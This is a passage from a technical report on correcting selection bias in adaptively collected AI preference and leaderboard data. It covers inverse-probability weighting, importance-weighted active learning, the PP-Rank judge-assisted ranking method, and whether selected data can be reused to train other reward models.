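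Kimbell concludes that the revision solved the problem, and reports that Bramley agreed in conversations in 2020 that it did so for a gap of 1.5 points and realistic differences between items. Kimbell is not neutral, since he worked on the project that created the method, but he also records Bramley's remaining doubt about whether adaptivity is worth it at all, given that random pairing gives a secure result and only takes longer. Kimbell answers that adaptivity is a matter of degree and can be reduced. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, chose to stop investigating an adaptive system of its own.

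RM, which bought the Goldsmiths algorithm, now offers it as RM Compare. In an undated post, *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, the company accepts that the inflation was real and tells users they can trust the revised system. It cites a 2025 study of spoken language in which high reliability figures matched other checks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one study of one kind of task.

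The company's later advice is harder to reconcile with its developers' own findings. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* suggests starting with about ten comparisons per item and adding more only if reliability is below 0.8. That is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended as a minimum. Stopping once the reliability estimate reaches 0.8 also makes sessions more likely to end when the estimate happens to be too high, just as stopping after a win raises an observed win rate.

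### What applies to AI preference data

None of the school studies used AI preference data, so how far their results apply depends on the mechanism.

The bias in averages is a mathematical result and applies to any kind of item. For instance, it could affect the average rating of each source model if the collector gave more labels to models that had done well so far. It matters less for individual responses in a typical reward model dataset, because nobody uses the average for each response.

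A stretched scale is most likely when a project compares a small set of models or responses repeatedly, pairs those with similar records, and collects only a few dozen comparisons for each. An established model on Chatbot Arena has thousands of votes, which should make the effect small, but a model with few votes is more susceptible to it. Noisy judgements increase the effect, and because annotators often disagree about AI responses, early results in preference data may depend on luck even more than those in the essay comparisons did.

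The effect on reward models is less clear. Comparisons of similar responses elsewhere in the dataset can correct for one response's early luck, but a mistake about a shared feature could affect thousands of scores at once. Rules that choose pairs with large predicted gaps, the opposite of Swiss pairing, should cause less stretching of this kind, but the school experiments didn't test them.

The bootstrap correction could in principle work for reward models. It would need the original candidates and selection rule, and each simulated run would involve retraining the selector after every batch. That may be practical with small reward models but require a lot of compute with large ones.

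A cheaper check is to label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs and compare the results with the fitted scores. If the scores predict 99% wins for a group of pairs and the higher-scored items win only 82%, the scores are too spread out for those pairs, although a wrong preference model could produce the same mismatch. Dividing all the scores by about three would lower those predictions to about 82%, but it would not change the ranking, including any positions that items reached through early luck.

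## Correcting with selection probabilities

If a collector chose comparisons at random and saved the selection probabilities, a later user can correct for unequal selection by weighting each comparison by one divided by its probability. A comparison that had a 1% chance of being chosen gets a weight of 100. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method for sample surveys in 1952, and it applies to adaptive collection with little change. Difficulties arise when probabilities are very small or weren't saved, or when the selection rule could never have chosen some comparisons.

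### Why dividing by the probability removes the bias

In a pool of N comparisons between models A and B, yᵢ is 1 if A wins comparison i and 0 if it loses, and pᵢ is the probability that the rule selects that comparison. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of A's win rate over the whole pool sums yᵢ/pᵢ over the selected comparisons and divides by N.

A single comparison adds yᵢ/pᵢ to the total if the rule selects it and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is

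pᵢ × (yᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = yᵢ

If the collector labels comparison i with probability pᵢ, and each labelled comparison is weighted by 1/pᵢ, then each comparison's expected contribution is what it would have contributed if the collector had labelled everything. The estimate is therefore right on average. This requires every pᵢ to be greater than zero, which is called the positivity condition.

In the example from the start of the report, A wins 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones, and the pool contains 8,000 easy prompts and 2,000 hard ones. If the rule selects 200 easy prompts and 800 hard ones, the selection probabilities are 2.5% and 40%, so the weights are 40 and 2.5. A wins 180 of the easy comparisons and 400 of the hard ones, a raw win rate of 58%. The weighted total is 180 × 40 + 400 × 2.5 = 8,200 wins out of 10,000, which matches the true win rate of 82%.

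### Probabilities that depend on earlier answers

In adaptive collection the probabilities change from round to round, but the same argument works one round at a time. Given everything recorded before a round, the selection probability is a known number, and dividing by it makes that round's average contribution equal to the true win rate. This holds whatever the earlier answers were, so it also holds on average over all possible histories. Hadad and colleagues point out that the proof depends on dividing by the number of rounds, which is fixed in advance. An ordinary average divides by the number of times the rule chose an option, which depends on chance results in the early rounds.

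Suppose a chatbot with a true win rate of 50% always gets a second comparison after a win but has only a 20% chance of one after a loss. A second result that follows a loss has a weight of 5.

| Result | Chance | Ordinary average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses, no second comparison | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Loses twice | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loses, then wins | 5% | 50% | 250% |
| Wins, then loses | 25% | 50% | 50% |
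| Wins twice | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many repetitions | | 40% | 50% |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but one time in twenty it is an impossible 250%. Analysts often avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds, which keeps a win rate between 0% and 100%. The estimate for "loses, then wins" becomes 5/6, or 83%. This version is slightly biased in small samples, and with only two rounds it averages 42%, hardly better than the ordinary average. The bias shrinks with more rounds, provided the probabilities don't become too small.

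### A weighted Bradley–Terry fit

To fit a weighted Bradley–Terry model, the analyst multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight. Chiang and colleagues do this for Chatbot Arena so that every pairing counts equally. For a different mix of opponents, the analyst sets the weight to the pair's target share of comparisons divided by its selection probability.

In the A–B–C example, A–B and A–C each had 47.5% of the labels and B–C had 5%. A came first, although equal sampling would have put B first. Weighting makes each B–C comparison count 0.475/0.05 = 9.5 times as much as each of the others, so all three pairs have the same total weight. The scores then return to their equal-sampling values of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

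If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the unweighted fit would already estimate the right scores, and weighting would usually just add noise. Weighting is useful in case the model is wrong. It also requires the analyst to state how much each pair should count, which makes explicit what the fit is meant to estimate.

Arena says in its 2026 policy that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased no matter how it sets the sampling probabilities. This is a fair claim about pair selection in large samples, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. Reweighting doesn't correct for who visits the site or what they ask. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which reuses Arena's votes, applies the same kind of weights to its win counts.

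### What weighting does to precision

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few labels. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size devised by Leslie Kish, a survey statistician:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 labels in the A–B–C example, 950 have a weight of 1 and 50 have a weight of 9.5. The weights sum to 1,425 and their squares sum to 5,462.5, so the effective sample size is 1,425²/5,462.5, or about 372.

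This is only a rough guide, because the formula uses the weights but not the answers. In an estimate of B's average win rate against its two rivals, for example, the heavily weighted B–C labels add no noise because everyone prefers B to C. The uncertainty comes from the 475 A–B labels, and a dataset divided evenly among the three pairs would need 1,425 labels to include that many. The 1,000 adaptive labels therefore give a more precise estimate than 1,000 evenly divided ones. If people had been split 50/50 between B and C, the adaptive labels would have been only as precise as about 267 evenly divided ones. The formula also treats labels as independent, so fifty B–C labels from one person count as much as fifty from different people.

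An analyst with real data wouldn't know that B always beats C. Fifty wins out of fifty are compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%, so a standard error of zero for that pair would be too small.

### Importance-weighted active learning

The same weights can go into training. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, describe a procedure for items that arrive one at a time:

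1. Use the labels collected so far to set a probability for the new item.
2. Flip a coin with that probability of heads.
3. On heads, get a label and store the item with a weight of one divided by the probability. On tails, skip it.
4. Refit the model to minimise the weighted loss.

One of their rules keeps every candidate model whose weighted loss is close to the best so far. It sets the probability of labeling a new item to the largest difference in loss between any two of these models on that item, so items on which the models agree are rarely labeled. They prove that if the probabilities never fall below some minimum, the procedure eventually finds the best available model, even if none is correct. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that the weighted error estimate is unbiased for any rule whose probabilities stay above zero.

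In the worst case, with a minimum probability of 10%, the guarantee allows for up to 200 times as many examples as ordinary training. Results on five standard datasets were much better. A version with that minimum used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than training on all the labels. These datasets were small classification problems, not preference data.

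Rare items with large weights can still increase a model's errors. Van Tulder (2012), in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, built a dataset with two dense clusters and a thin ring of outliers around them. With 10,000 candidates available, a classifier trained on the weighted sample had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for one trained on a random sample. The cause was often a single outlier with a large weight. But the problem was hard to produce on purpose and appeared only when the ring had just the right density.

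### Drawing from a fixed pool

Most collectors of preference data start with a fixed pool and don't label the same item twice. Later draws can then come only from what is left, and plain inverse weights for those draws miss the part of the pool that already has labels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a weight that allows for this:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/k − 1)

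Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels in the finished dataset, m is the item's position in the selection order, and k is the rule's probability of picking that item divided by its probability under a uniform draw from the remaining pool. If the rule is uniform, k and all the weights equal 1.

The weight of the first item selected from a pool of 10,000 depends on its selection probability and on how many items the collector labels in total. With 500 labels, the weight is 0.52 if the item was twice as likely to be selected as under a uniform draw, and 1.95 if it was half as likely. With 5,000 labels, these weights are 0.75 and 1.50. If the collector labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1 because there is no selection bias to correct.

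Weighting can make an estimate more or less noisy, depending on the selection probabilities. If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the model's loss on each item, the weighted estimate would equal the pool average for any number of labels. Nobody can know the losses in advance, but a rule that tends to pick high-loss items gets part of the benefit.

Removing the bias can make a model worse. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction helped when they trained a linear regression, but slightly reduced accuracy on new images when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The network's accuracy fell even though the correction removed the bias from the loss estimates without making them noisier.

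They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling out. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss looks too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the loss look too high. The correction removes the second error but leaves the first. In linear regression there was little overfitting to cancel, so the correction clearly helped.

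A large reward model is more like the neural network than the linear regression, but these experiments used image data and small models. It makes sense to train one model with weights and one without, then test both on randomly chosen comparisons held out from training. The case for weighting is much stronger when the data are used to evaluate a finished model, because that model can't overfit them.

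### Keeping the weights under control

Unbiased estimates can still have misleading confidence intervals. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a two-option trial in which the early leader gets 90% of the later observations. Those later observations get a weight of 1.1 for the leader and 10 for the other option. As a result, an option's weighted estimate has about four times as much variance in runs where the option falls behind as in runs where it leads. Across all runs, the estimates don't follow a bell curve, even with a million observations per run.

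Their solution has two parts. First, they predict each result from earlier data and apply the large weight only to the difference between the result and the prediction. Second, they multiply each round's contribution by √p, where p is the selection probability. A round's variance is proportional to 1/p, so this makes every round contribute the same variance. The weight on a label becomes 1/√p, and the divisor becomes the sum of √p over all rounds. In the example, the late weights fall from 10 to 3.2 for the trailing option and from 1.1 to 1.05 for the leader. The estimate has a small bias that disappears with more data, and its confidence intervals are valid in large samples as long as the probabilities don't shrink too fast.

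In simulations with three options and 100,000 rounds, intervals based on such weights had roughly the right coverage even when the worst option got only about 50 observations. But the ordinary average was often closer to the truth, especially when the options were clearly different, so someone who needs only a point estimate may be better off without the weights. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides similar intervals for rules that also use context, which in preference data would include the prompt.

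The selection probabilities can also fail to converge. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2026) study rules that rely on a wrong model. They find that a rule that always picks the option with the highest sum of estimated value and uncertainty bonus may switch between options indefinitely or settle on different choices in different runs. Ordinary confidence intervals are then invalid. Rules whose probabilities change gradually with the estimates are much safer. A simple check is to plot the saved probabilities over time. If they still fluctuate sharply in the last rounds, there is little reason to trust the intervals.

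### PP-Rank: adding an automated judge

Even a busy leaderboard can have too few votes to rank models precisely. In October 2026, the confidence set for the top model's rank on Arena's maths leaderboard ran from 1st to 29th. PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues published in November 2026, combines inverse-probability weights with the predictions of an automated judge, which can compare responses that no person has rated.

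Without a judge, the fitted scores are those that satisfy this equation for every model:

sum over its comparisons of (result − predicted win probability) / selection probability = 0

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In other words, each model's weighted wins must match the number that its score predicts. PP-Rank uses the judge's predictions as well:

λ × (judge's surplus on unlabelled prompts) + weighted average of (human surplus − λ × judge's surplus) = 0

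"Surplus" means the result, or the judge's prediction of it, minus the win probability that the scores imply. The first term covers every pair of models on a large set of unlabelled prompts. The second term corrects the judge's errors using only the comparisons that people labelled, weighted by the inverse of their selection probabilities. λ controls how much weight the judge's predictions get.

For example, suppose the judge predicts that A beats B 70% of the time on the unlabelled prompts. On the prompts that people have labelled, A's weighted win rate is 72% according to the judge and 64% according to people. The judge seems to overrate A by 8 points, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. With λ = 0, the estimate is the weighted human figure, 64%.

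PP-Rank estimates the best λ from the data and can use a different value for each pair of models. A poor judge gets a λ near zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that, in large samples, adding the judge never increases the total variance of the estimated scores. The proof assumes that the selection probabilities converge and stay above a fixed minimum, and that people's preferences don't change over time.

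They tested the method on responses from ten language models to about 64,000 prompts. A reward model played the part of the human voters, and the judge was an average of ten automated judges. Each of the 1,000 trials had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. Four selection rules took turns, each of which chose a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time:

- **Greedy** otherwise picks pairs from the current top five models.
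- **Uncertainty** favours pairs with similar scores.
- **Arena 2024** is the rule that Chiang and colleagues described.
- **Arena 2025** gives each model in the top 30% three times the usual weight.

The table shows how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true gap between two models' scores, for whichever of the 45 gaps had the worst coverage.

| Selection rule | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | Judge only | PP-Rank |
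|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% | 0% | 87% |
| Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% | 0% | 88% |

The weights account for the improvement in coverage. The unweighted fit does well only under the Arena 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. PPI++, an earlier method, combines votes with a judge but assumes ordinary random sampling. Its coverage was 86% under the Arena 2024 rule, 17% under Arena 2025 and 0% under the other two rules.

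Adding the judge makes the scores more precise. PP-Rank reduced their mean squared error by 30% to 36%, depending on the rule, compared with weighted votes alone. In a separate test with a rule designed to find the best model, it identified that model with confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for weighted votes alone. These figures come from simulated voters, and real people may be harder for a judge to predict.

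With a more precise estimate, the collector can also use expensive models less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens and a rule that favored the cheapest pair. PP-Rank lowered the minimum probability for the other pairs as far as possible without losing precision. The number of votes stayed at 5,000, so this reduced the cost of running the models but not the cost of human labels.

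| Correlation between the judge's prediction and the true preference probability | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The savings fall quickly as the judge gets worse. A correlation of 0.71 saves only about a seventh of the cost, though it would be respectable for many other purposes.

The minimum probability also cannot shrink towards zero, however good the judge is, unless the judge predicts every individual vote. At the usual rate of improvement, four times as many rounds halve the error. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of selecting a pair shrinks towards zero and votes on that pair are noisy, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve that fast, because additional rounds bring too few new votes on the pair. Even a judge that correctly predicts that exactly 70% of votes will favor A isn't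 an exception, because it can't predict which votes will favor B. The estimate can still eventually reach the true win rate, but more slowly, if the probability shrinks gradually enough for votes on the pair to keep accumulating.

### When nobody saved the probabilities

The best substitute for recorded probabilities is to replay the selector. This requires its saved state from each round, the candidate pool and the exact rule. For a random rule such as double Thompson sampling, the analyst repeats the draw thousands of times from the same state and counts how often each pair comes up. If a pair comes up 30 times in 10,000 draws, its probability is about 0.3%, with a standard error of about a fifth of that value. Each round needs its own replay from the recorded history, because rerunning the whole collection would produce different answers and therefore different probabilities.

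Replaying a deterministic rule gives selection probabilities of only one or zero. The selection may still have hidden randomness, since Farquhar and colleagues note that the scores behind such rules are often very noisy. An analyst could retrain the selector with different random seeds and count how often it picks each item. This is defensible if the original seed was arbitrary, but it takes a lot of compute, and many items may never be picked.

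An analyst who doesn't have the selector must estimate the probabilities from the data. If selection depended only on an item's group, counting the items in each group is enough. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks language-model agents by their results in games, weights each result by one divided by the number of results for that game, so each game counts equally. The same approach would work for the three pairs in the A–B–C example. But it takes an ordinary average within each group, so it doesn't remove the bias from early luck.

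If selection depended on many characteristics, the classifier from the audit can estimate each candidate's probability of selection, but it may leave out something that affected both the selection and the answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of correction in a rare case where the true answer was known. It measured a property of language models' reasoning, which was about 58% on the problems the models had solved correctly and 50.7% on all problems. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps lowered the first estimate to 56.4%, removing only 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The weights showed no sign of a problem, since the largest was 3.8 and the effective sample size was a healthy 472.

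Estimated probabilities close to zero produce enormous weights, so analysts often trim them. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), for example, cuts off its weights at the 95th percentile. Trimming reduces noise but brings back some of the bias, as the A–B–C example shows:

| Largest weight allowed | B–C's share of the total weight | Effective sample size | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
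| 9.5 (no trimming) | 33% | 372 | B |
| 5 | 21% | 655 | B |
| 3 | 14% | 864 | A |
| 1 (no weighting) | 5% | 1,000 | A |

The effective sample size keeps improving with more trimming even as the ranking becomes less accurate, so it is a bad guide to how much to trim. Reporting the result at several cut-offs is better. If the ranking changes between them, the data don't determine which ranking is correct.

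### Gaps that no weight can fill

Under a deterministic top-k rule, the selected items all have a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. The other items have a selection probability of 0, so their weight of 1/0 is undefined. Van Tulder illustrates the danger with four groups in a row, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. If the first labels come from the two small groups in the middle, a rule that selects only items near the current dividing line may never leave that region. The result can be high confidence in a line that is far from the best one.

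A deterministic rule can avoid gaps if it chooses the next pair of models from past votes alone, before the next visitor's prompt arrives, as a rule on a site like Arena might. Each pair that keeps coming up then gets a representative mix of prompts, so ordinary averages within that pair are accurate in large samples. Gaps appear when the rule uses the prompt or the responses to choose, as most rules for training reward models do.

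Very small probabilities can have the same effect in practice. If each of 10,000 rounds has a 0.01% chance of selecting a certain kind of comparison, there is a 37% chance that the dataset contains none. Adding up the inverse-probability weights within each part of the pool is a useful check. The total should be close to the number of candidates there, and a much lower total means that part is barely represented.

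The last step is to work out how much the gap could matter. Suppose the weighted data put A's win rate at 62% for the 90% of the pool that the rule could select. A's win rate on the other 10% must be between 0% and 100%, so its overall rate is between 55.8% and 65.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Both bounds are above 50%, so the gap is harmless if the question was whether A beats B.

In the A–B–C dataset with no B–C labels, the bounds are less helpful. A's average win rate is 60%, while B's could be from 20% to 70%, depending on how it does against C. B comes first only if it beats C more than 80% of the time, and we can't tell from the dataset whether it does.

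If the bounds are too wide and new labels can't be collected, the user can narrow the target quantity to what the data cover. The 62% is a good estimate for the reachable part of the pool, and the A–B–C dataset gives A's win rate against each rival. The user should decide what to leave out based on the selection probabilities, before seeing how the results change, and should state what the new figure covers. For example, "A wins 62% of the time on prompts under 500 words" is a useful result if the rule never selected longer prompts. Without the length limit, the claim would include prompts that nobody compared.

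## Training a different reward model on the data

A reward model has to predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared, so it needs enough examples in every region where it will be used, not just a good average. Van Tulder calls a selection reusable if a consumer learns at least as much from it as from a random sample of the same size. The comparison is averaged over many runs, since one adaptive dataset can be better or worse than one random sample by luck. The definition also applies to one consumer at a time, so a dataset might be reusable for a small reward model but not for a large one, or for one built on Llama but not for one built on Qwen.

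### Why no selection suits every consumer

An adaptive rule saves labels by skipping candidates that seem unlikely to improve the selector. Some regions therefore get fewer labels than they would in a random sample of the same size, and a different reward model that depends on those regions would do better with the random sample.

Van Tulder illustrates this with four groups of items along a line. From left to right they contain 1%, 49%, 49% and 1% of the data, and their labels alternate between plus and minus. The selector can draw only one dividing line. Its best line separates the two large groups and misclassifies both small ones, so labels from the ends don't help it and it selects few of them. A more flexible classifier could get all four groups right, but only with enough labels from the ends. In simulations, such a classifier made more errors when trained on the selected data than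 on random data, especially when there were few labels.

Weighted error estimates are right on average, so Beygelzimer and colleagues had claimed that their importance weights would make the data reusable. But the weights restore only a group's share of the total, not the information from the labels that weren't collected. Suppose a random sample would contain ten labels from a small group, while the adaptive sample contains two, each with five times the usual weight. If annotators give the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of ten labels is right about 90% of the time, breaking ties at random. The majority of two is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single label, even with the extra weight.

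With a hundred times as much data, the group would have 200 labels and the problem would nearly disappear. A consumer can also benefit overall if the gains from better data elsewhere outweigh its losses in the neglected region.

Van Tulder looked for conditions that would guarantee reusability. The selector must be able to learn every pattern that the consumer can, since otherwise it may skip the labels needed to check patterns it can't represent. The consumer must also be able to learn the selector's best solution. With limited data, even these conditions are not enough. Requiring that the consumer can also learn each of the selector's intermediate solutions would guarantee reusability, but then the two models are almost the same. Many collectors of preference data deliberately break the first condition by using a small, fast selector to gather data for a larger model.

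Without a guarantee, the result depends on the models and the data. Van Tulder combined a linear selector with six kinds of consumer on five datasets. The weighted selections beat random samples for one flexible classifier on a handwriting task, but did worse than random for some other consumers on data about cars and lung cancer. Removing the weights often helped where the weighted data had failed, but hurt on the handwriting task. Tomanek and Morik's earlier tests were just as inconclusive. They did not confirm that similar learners can share data, though that would be a natural guess.

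### Changing the model after collection

Lowell and colleagues tested reuse with models that are now outdated, but their design is still worth copying. They took public datasets and hid the labels. Each selector model started with a small random sample, then repeatedly chose the items it was most uncertain about until it had labels for 10% or 20% of the pool. They then trained every kind of model on each selector's data and on random samples of the same size, and averaged the results over ten runs.

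The table shows accuracy at 20% of the pool on one task, deciding whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The SVM is a simple linear classifier, and the CNN and LSTM are small neural networks.

| Model trained | Random data | Data chosen by SVM | Data chosen by CNN | Data chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CNN | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
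| LSTM | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

The SVM gained whichever model selected its training data, while the LSTM lost up to two points when other models selected its data. Across four text classification tasks, models trained on data they had selected themselves beat models trained on random data in 60.9% of the reported cases, compared with 37.5% when a different model had selected the data.

Transfer worked much better in named-entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Data chosen by another model matched or beat random data in every reported case. On a large collection of news, conversation and web text, for example, a neural network scored 84.6 when trained on random data and 85.2 when trained on data chosen by an older statistical model. This may be because most words aren't names, so sentences with several uncertain names are useful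 for training any model. If so, reuse depends on whether the selected data is useful for every model, which is hard to know in advance for preference data.

Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, found the same problem in transformers and call it acquisition–successor mismatch. In named-entity recognition, ELECTRA did clearly worse when trained on data that DistilBERT had chosen than on data it had chosen itself. BERT had no such loss with DistilBERT's data. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, so the two are uncertain about similar items. ELECTRA also did worse when the full-sized BERT chose the data, so DistilBERT's smaller size was not the main cause.

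Their remedy uses automatic labels to fill in what the selector skipped:

1. A small imitation of a larger model chooses the items that people label.
2. The larger model trains on those labels.
3. It then labels the rest of the pool.
4. A filter removes automatic labels that look wrong.
5. The new model trains on the human labels and the remaining automatic ones.

With this procedure, the new model usually did as well as if it had chosen its own data. When the new model labelled the rest of the pool itself, it recovered only part of the lost performance. Tsvigun and colleagues warn that the extra labels can do harm if the model producing them is much weaker than the new one. They recommend training with and without the extra labels and comparing the results on held-out data.

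A similar approach might work for preference data if the collector kept the unselected pairs. The user would train a reward model from the selector's family, use it to label those pairs, and train the new reward model on all the pairs. But in a region with few human labels, the automatic labels are mostly guesses, and the new model would learn them as if they were annotators' choices. The method has also worked only on tasks with correct answers, and predicting people's preferences is harder.

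### A Qwen selector and a Llama reward model

The experiment by Melikidze and colleagues is much closer to current practice. Their selector placed 20 small scoring networks on top of a frozen reward model built on Qwen 3. The reward model they evaluated started from a separate, Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. Every selection rule chose one pair per prompt, using the same 30 response models and roughly 60,000 prompts, so random pairs provide a baseline of equal size.

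The next table shows the average quality gap within the selected pairs, on the AI judge's scale of 1 to 5, and the results for both uses. The reward model column gives the improvement on RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering areas such as factuality, maths and safety. The chatbot column gives the average improvement on four other benchmarks after direct preference optimization.

| Selection | Gap in quality | Reward model | Chatbot |
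|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.3 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest uncertainty about the pair | 0.5 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Random pair | 1.0 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Small Qwen against large Qwen | 1.6 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 2.6 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2.8 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 3.3 | +0.318 | +0.111 |

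For chatbots, pairs with wider gaps generally worked better. The fixed Qwen pairs show that wide gaps were not enough for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity, since every comparison involves the same two models. The labels are another possible cause, because that dataset assumes the large model's response is better instead of using the judge. A reward model could fit such data perfectly by learning to recognise which model wrote each response, which would help little in comparing responses from any other source.

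The Qwen pairs' lead in the chatbot column also depends heavily on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, the Qwen pairs improved scores by an average of 0.077, compared with 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.036 for random pairs.

The two rules that favor large gaps appear to be the best choice for someone who doesn't yet know how they will use the data. The evidence is strong for chatbots and weaker for reward models. The researchers tuned the selector separately for each use and picked the settings that scored best on the benchmarks they report, so a rule's two scores may come from different datasets. Random selection has no such settings. When the researchers repeated the collection with five random seeds, the reward models' average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.282 for the largest optimistic gap and 0.277 for double reversed Thompson sampling, about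 the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. But the same two rules gave chatbots average gains of 0.101 and 0.114, more than twice the gain from random pairs.

Results on other sets of prompts are more encouraging. This table shows the reward models' gains, with the prompts' original preference dataset for comparison.

| Prompts | Random pairs | Largest uncertainty | Largest optimistic gap | Double reversed Thompson | Qwen pairs | Original dataset |
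|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (about 60,000) | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.339 | 0.312 | 0.100 | 0.295 |
| Skywork (80,000) | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.377 |
| Both combined (140,000) | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.309 | 0.153 | 0.378 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.348 | 0.085 | 0.297 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as real, and by that standard the two gap-seeking rules beat random pairs in seven of the eight comparisons. The uncertainty rule beat random pairs on the Skywork and combined prompts but did clearly worse on Tulu 3, so a rule that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. The original Skywork pairs, which their developers curated for reward models, were better than any pairs the adaptive rules selected from the same prompts.

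The training method matters as well as the model. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to direct preference optimization that also tune a chatbot directly on comparisons. The Qwen pairs beat random pairs by 0.091 with direct preference optimization, but trailed them by 0.025 with IPO and 0.021 with SimPO. Training with IPO on pairs chosen for uncertainty cut the chatbot's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 76% to about 0.1%, even though the same selection rule had produced a good reward model.

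Reward models also needed more data than chatbots did. With the gap-seeking rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons were enough to produce a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs, but a reward model needed about 40,000 to match one trained on a full dataset collected without active selection. A small dataset that worked well for tuning a chatbot may therefore be too small for training a reward model.

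These results may be better than reuse would typically give. The selector was built on a strong reward model that had already learned from many comparisons, so its early choices were probably better than those of a selector trained from scratch. The judge that supplied the labels was also a Qwen model, so its preferences may resemble those of the Qwen-based selector. On one benchmark, the judge agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time.

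### When selection adds little in the first place

Reuse is pointless if selection didn't help even the model that did the selecting. Oh and colleagues tested whether it helps by letting chatbots choose comparisons for their own training. As each chatbot changed, it generated new responses, and an automated judge labelled either random pairs or pairs with large predicted gaps from the prompts where the chatbot was least certain. The study didn't train a different model on the selected data, so it tests active selection and not reuse.

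The gain was small or absent overall, and random pairs did better with GPT-5-mini as the judge and prompts about harmful requests. The table shows how often each tuned chatbot beat its starting version, averaged over three runs.

| Chatbot | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds compared with 9. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from a modern chatbot are already informative enough for random pairs to work well, but they tested only one selection rule.

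The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. With a reward model called Beaver as the judge, training Gemma 2B on random pairs lowered its scores on tests of general ability by an average of 9.55 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across the three runs. With active selection, the average change was +0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The random-pair results are consistent with one run losing about 30 points while the other two barely changed. In one such collapse, the chatbot eventually gave an empty response to all 16 test prompts, yet the judge still scored it above the starting version more than 70% of the time.

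The benefit was much smaller for the stronger base models. Still, a user who trains only once on each dataset could easily miss this kind of difference, or mistake one unlucky run for evidence about the data.

### Why weights may fade in large networks

Inverse-probability weights have another limitation when the new reward model is a large neural network. A simple model can't fit every comparison, so the weights determine how it trades them off. In the earlier example of a reward model that uses only length, the weights determine whether it learns to favour long answers or short ones.

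A large network may be able to fit all the comparisons. If training continues until it does, the network will score the labelled winner higher in every comparison, whatever the weights were. The weights still affect the early part of training. The training signal from each comparison is its weight multiplied by the probability that the model still gives to the losing answer. At the start, when every pair is at 50%, a comparison with a weight of 10 has a signal of 5 and one with a weight of 1 has a signal of 0.5, so the heavier comparison has much more influence. Once the model scores the heavier comparison's winner three points above its loser, that comparison's signal falls to 10 × 4.7%, or about 0.5.

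Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weights changed a network's predictions early in training, but the effect faded as the network made more passes through the data. Some forms of regularisation, which limit how closely a network fits its training data, restored part of the effect.

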